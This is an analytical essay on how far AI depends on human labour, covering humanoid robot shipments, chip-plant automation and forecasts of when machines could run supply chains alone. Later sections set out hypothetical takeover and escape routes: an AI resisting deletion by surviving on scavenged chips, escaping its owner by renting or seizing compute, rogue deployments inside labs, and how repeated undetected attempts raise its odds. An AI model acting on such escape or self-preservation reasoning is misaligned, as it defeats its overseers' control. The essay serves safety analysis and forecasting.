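Companies shipped about 20,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The table shows estimates from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026).

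| Who made the estimate | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Bank of America | – | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

These robots do less work than one might expect from the numbers. TechCentral.ie reports that research institutes and companies bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025 to collect data for training AI. Carmakers, among the main early users, usually try out only a few at a time.

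Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies that shipments will grow by about 70 per cent a year. If that growth continued and no robot wore out, the world would have 10 million humanoids in about 2034 and 100 million in about 2039. A tenfold disagreement over how many robots an AI would need changes the date by only about five years. The date depends much more on whether growth can stay that fast, which it probably can't unless the robots become useful enough that people keep buying them.

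Ordinary factory robots are far more common, but their number is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9 per cent in 2025. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 per cent a year. This fits Lee's expectation that most automation will come from specialised machines working beside people. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and a person can bring it parts.

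### Automating chip plants

Chip plants may be the hardest part of the supply chain to run without people, because much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

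Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. She also thinks AI may become a good enough learner to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee questions how profitable the automation would be, since replacing the staff might save only their wages. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more plants, because TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable. But robots that can only do physical work won't help much if the plants lack expertise.

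Samsung's experience suggests that automation can make production more reliable and efficient as well as save wages. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), a French news report, says that Samsung has cut production staff by about 85 per cent on the packaging lines it has converted to run without people. Breakdowns on those lines fell by nearly 90 per cent, and efficiency more than doubled. These are the company's own figures for a small part of its operations, and they do not cover the plants that etch chips. Samsung wants a fully unmanned plant by 2030, and TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel have similar goals.

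Much of the hardest work in automating chip plants remains. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's new robot team will probably start with routine equipment maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Lee expected people to remain necessary for this kind of work. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three companies, which make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, are working on a common charging standard for the mobile robots in their plants. The plants are probably a long way from running themselves, since the companies are still agreeing on how to charge the robots.

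A strike at Samsung in spring 2026 gives a rough idea of how much automation has already weakened its workers' leverage. Clubic reports that output fell by more than half on the lines that make chips for other companies, but by only 18 per cent in the more automated memory plants. The memory plants could not necessarily produce the remaining 82 per cent without people, since some staff presumably kept working, suppliers kept delivering, and a short strike doesn't show what would happen after months without maintenance.

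Chip plants also depend on mines, transport and thousands of components, and companies have less to gain from automating many of these. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do this work, just as language models learned to write both essays and code from the same broad training. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest.

### When machines can manage alone

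Lee's last 1 per cent could matter more than the other 99, because a plant that has automated 99 per cent of its work may still produce nothing if nobody does the rest. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, therefore measures progress by how much output would fall if people disappeared. Today, output in every major industry would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, greatly increase farm yields, but they don't plant and harvest crops on their own.

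*Adequacy* is her term for the point at which machines could first produce something by themselves. At *parity*, an industry would lose more output without its AI than without its people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner no longer helps a computer win.

In Mohseni's terms, adequacy is the point at which AI's independence rises above zero. Parity could come while people still had plenty of leverage. For example, if an industry would lose 80 per cent of its output without AI and 70 per cent without people, it has passed parity, but the AI's independence is only 0.3, well below the 0.8 at which exchange fails in one of Mohseni's examples.

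Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects parity in research a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems might learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of chips and power would then mostly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots. This sequence would take longer if AI researchers ran short of compute for experiments, or if Lee is right that good robot bodies are hard to make, whatever controls them.

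### Routes without humanoid robots

Lee suspects that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of the human body. Engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch, although aeroplanes are more advanced than birds in some ways. A human hand can also heal when cut, which no manufactured hand can do.

Cotra thinks AI might get around this problem by using biology. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines could replace much of today's supply chain without millions of humanoid robots.

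Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Bacteria show that machines of this kind are possible, but not how long it would take to design one that could do an AI's computing. This route accounts for much of the uncertainty in any forecast, because forecasters could not anticipate it from progress in robotics.

### Needing fewer people, or less skilled ones

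Long before AI could manage without people, it might need only a small number of them. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them what to do. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace people, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, because the work is spread around the world. If AI depends on a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there to do the jobs that robots can't.

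Cotra guesses that AI already needs only tens of millions of people, at most about 1 per cent of humanity. Any such number depends on which people are counted, since those who maintain power plants need farmers and doctors. She is most concerned about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then be able to take over with the help of a few willing or coerced people.

Leverage also depends on skill. An engineer who can maintain an advanced lithography machine is hard to replace and could ask for a lot. If an AI supplied the knowledge, almost anyone with working hands could take the engineer's place. Workers would then have to undercut one another, like Mohseni's competing groups, and hardly anyone could demand much from AI, even if it still could not survive without people.

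### Living off existing chips and solar panels

Some writers on AI safety argue that an AI could survive without a working economy. In their scenario, everyone has died and one AI as capable as a brilliant person is running on a single chip. It has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect chips, panels and parts from homes and data centres to run more copies of the AI and build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and these writers think chips could last for decades if the AI kept them clean and cool.

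That might give the AI time to rebuild a simpler chip industry. It could draw the circuits with electron beams instead of copying ASML's machines. Electron-beam machines are much easier to build but very slow, so companies could not afford to make most of their chips this way. An AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with these machines.

Critics reply that power grids would fail within days or weeks, and that chips and robots would soon break down without an industry to supply spare parts. The AI would also have far less compute for solving these problems. One critic estimated that it would take 300 years or more before AI systems could keep producing robots, but later accepted that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild slowly.

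The scenario assumes that a very capable AI would fit on one chip, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a model needs a few dozen. With cooling, 36 chips would draw about 50 kilowatts. At a yearly average of 80 watts per solar panel, the AI would need about 630 panels, plus batteries for the night. A single chip would need about 18 panels.

How long the chips last also matters. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, less than 3 per cent would be left after 20 years, compared with about half if only one in 30 failed each year. Lee thinks even humanity might need decades to restart the chip industry without its experts, so an AI that lost most of its chips within 20 years might not restart the industry in time.

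An AI surviving on a few scavenged chips would give up almost everything it could do with a working economy. But an AI that expected its owner to delete it might still prefer this to deletion, and its dependence on people would then do less to deter it from attacking.

### Whether an AI could get compute for itself

An AI could escape its owner's control without having its own chip plant, either by earning money and renting chips or by taking over computers that belong to someone else. It would still depend on people for chips and electricity, but no longer on one company.

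At 3 dollars per chip-hour, 36 chips would cost 108 dollars an hour, or about 950,000 dollars a year. That is more than most people earn, but the chips could handle many tasks at once, so a capable AI might earn enough to cover the cost. It would also have to pass identity checks and keep its copies running without attracting attention.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured some of the skills involved using 11 tests from *RepliBench*, a larger set that covers obtaining money, computers and a model's parameters, copying the model to new machines and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on the 11 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The first five models that researchers tried on the full set did not pose a credible threat, although they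 succeeded at many of the separate tasks. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

The UK AI Security Institute warns that its tests simplify real tasks, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An AI would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed, and the models were worst at the later ones. The institute had no evidence of models attempting to copy themselves unprompted. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

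An AI's success rates on separate tests overstate its chance of completing the whole sequence. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing all four would be 13 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would be 66 per cent. But if the AI could keep trying without being caught, even a 13 per cent chance per attempt would give it about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Detecting failed attempts is therefore as important as making each step harder.

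An AI might get the resources it needs without leaving its owner's data centre. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The company would pay for these agents' chips, electricity and repairs, but could cut them off once it found them.

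An AI that could run elsewhere would have a better fallback in dealing with its owner, but it would depend just as much on chipmakers and utilities. If it ran on rented chips, it might depend on more people than before, since it would need a cloud company willing to serve it as well as that company's suppliers.

### Signs that dependence is shrinking

Cotra would most like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs, and track how that number changes. Until then, the cost of humanoid robots and the time they can work between repairs are probably better guides than the number shipped. Lee says that fast progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people still had an essential role. Cotra disagrees, because specialised robots could also take over much of the work. She would also watch whether robot hands improve.

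In chip plants, the most important change would be robots taking over maintenance and unexpected repairs. A company could test this by running a plant or power station for a month without staff and recording each time someone had to step in. The test would also have to exclude suppliers and outside technicians, because they do much of the human work. Signs that AI systems might get compute for themselves are success at the later steps of doing so, especially keeping copies running, and attempts that nobody prompted.

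Cotra doubts that people will notice when AI first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its work to an AI that could barely do it. People may also get little warning before machines can run a supply chain without them. If machines can do 999 of a supply chain's 1,000 essential tasks, the chain produces nothing once people are gone and any stocks have run out. When machines learn the last task, it might suddenly be able to produce a great deal.
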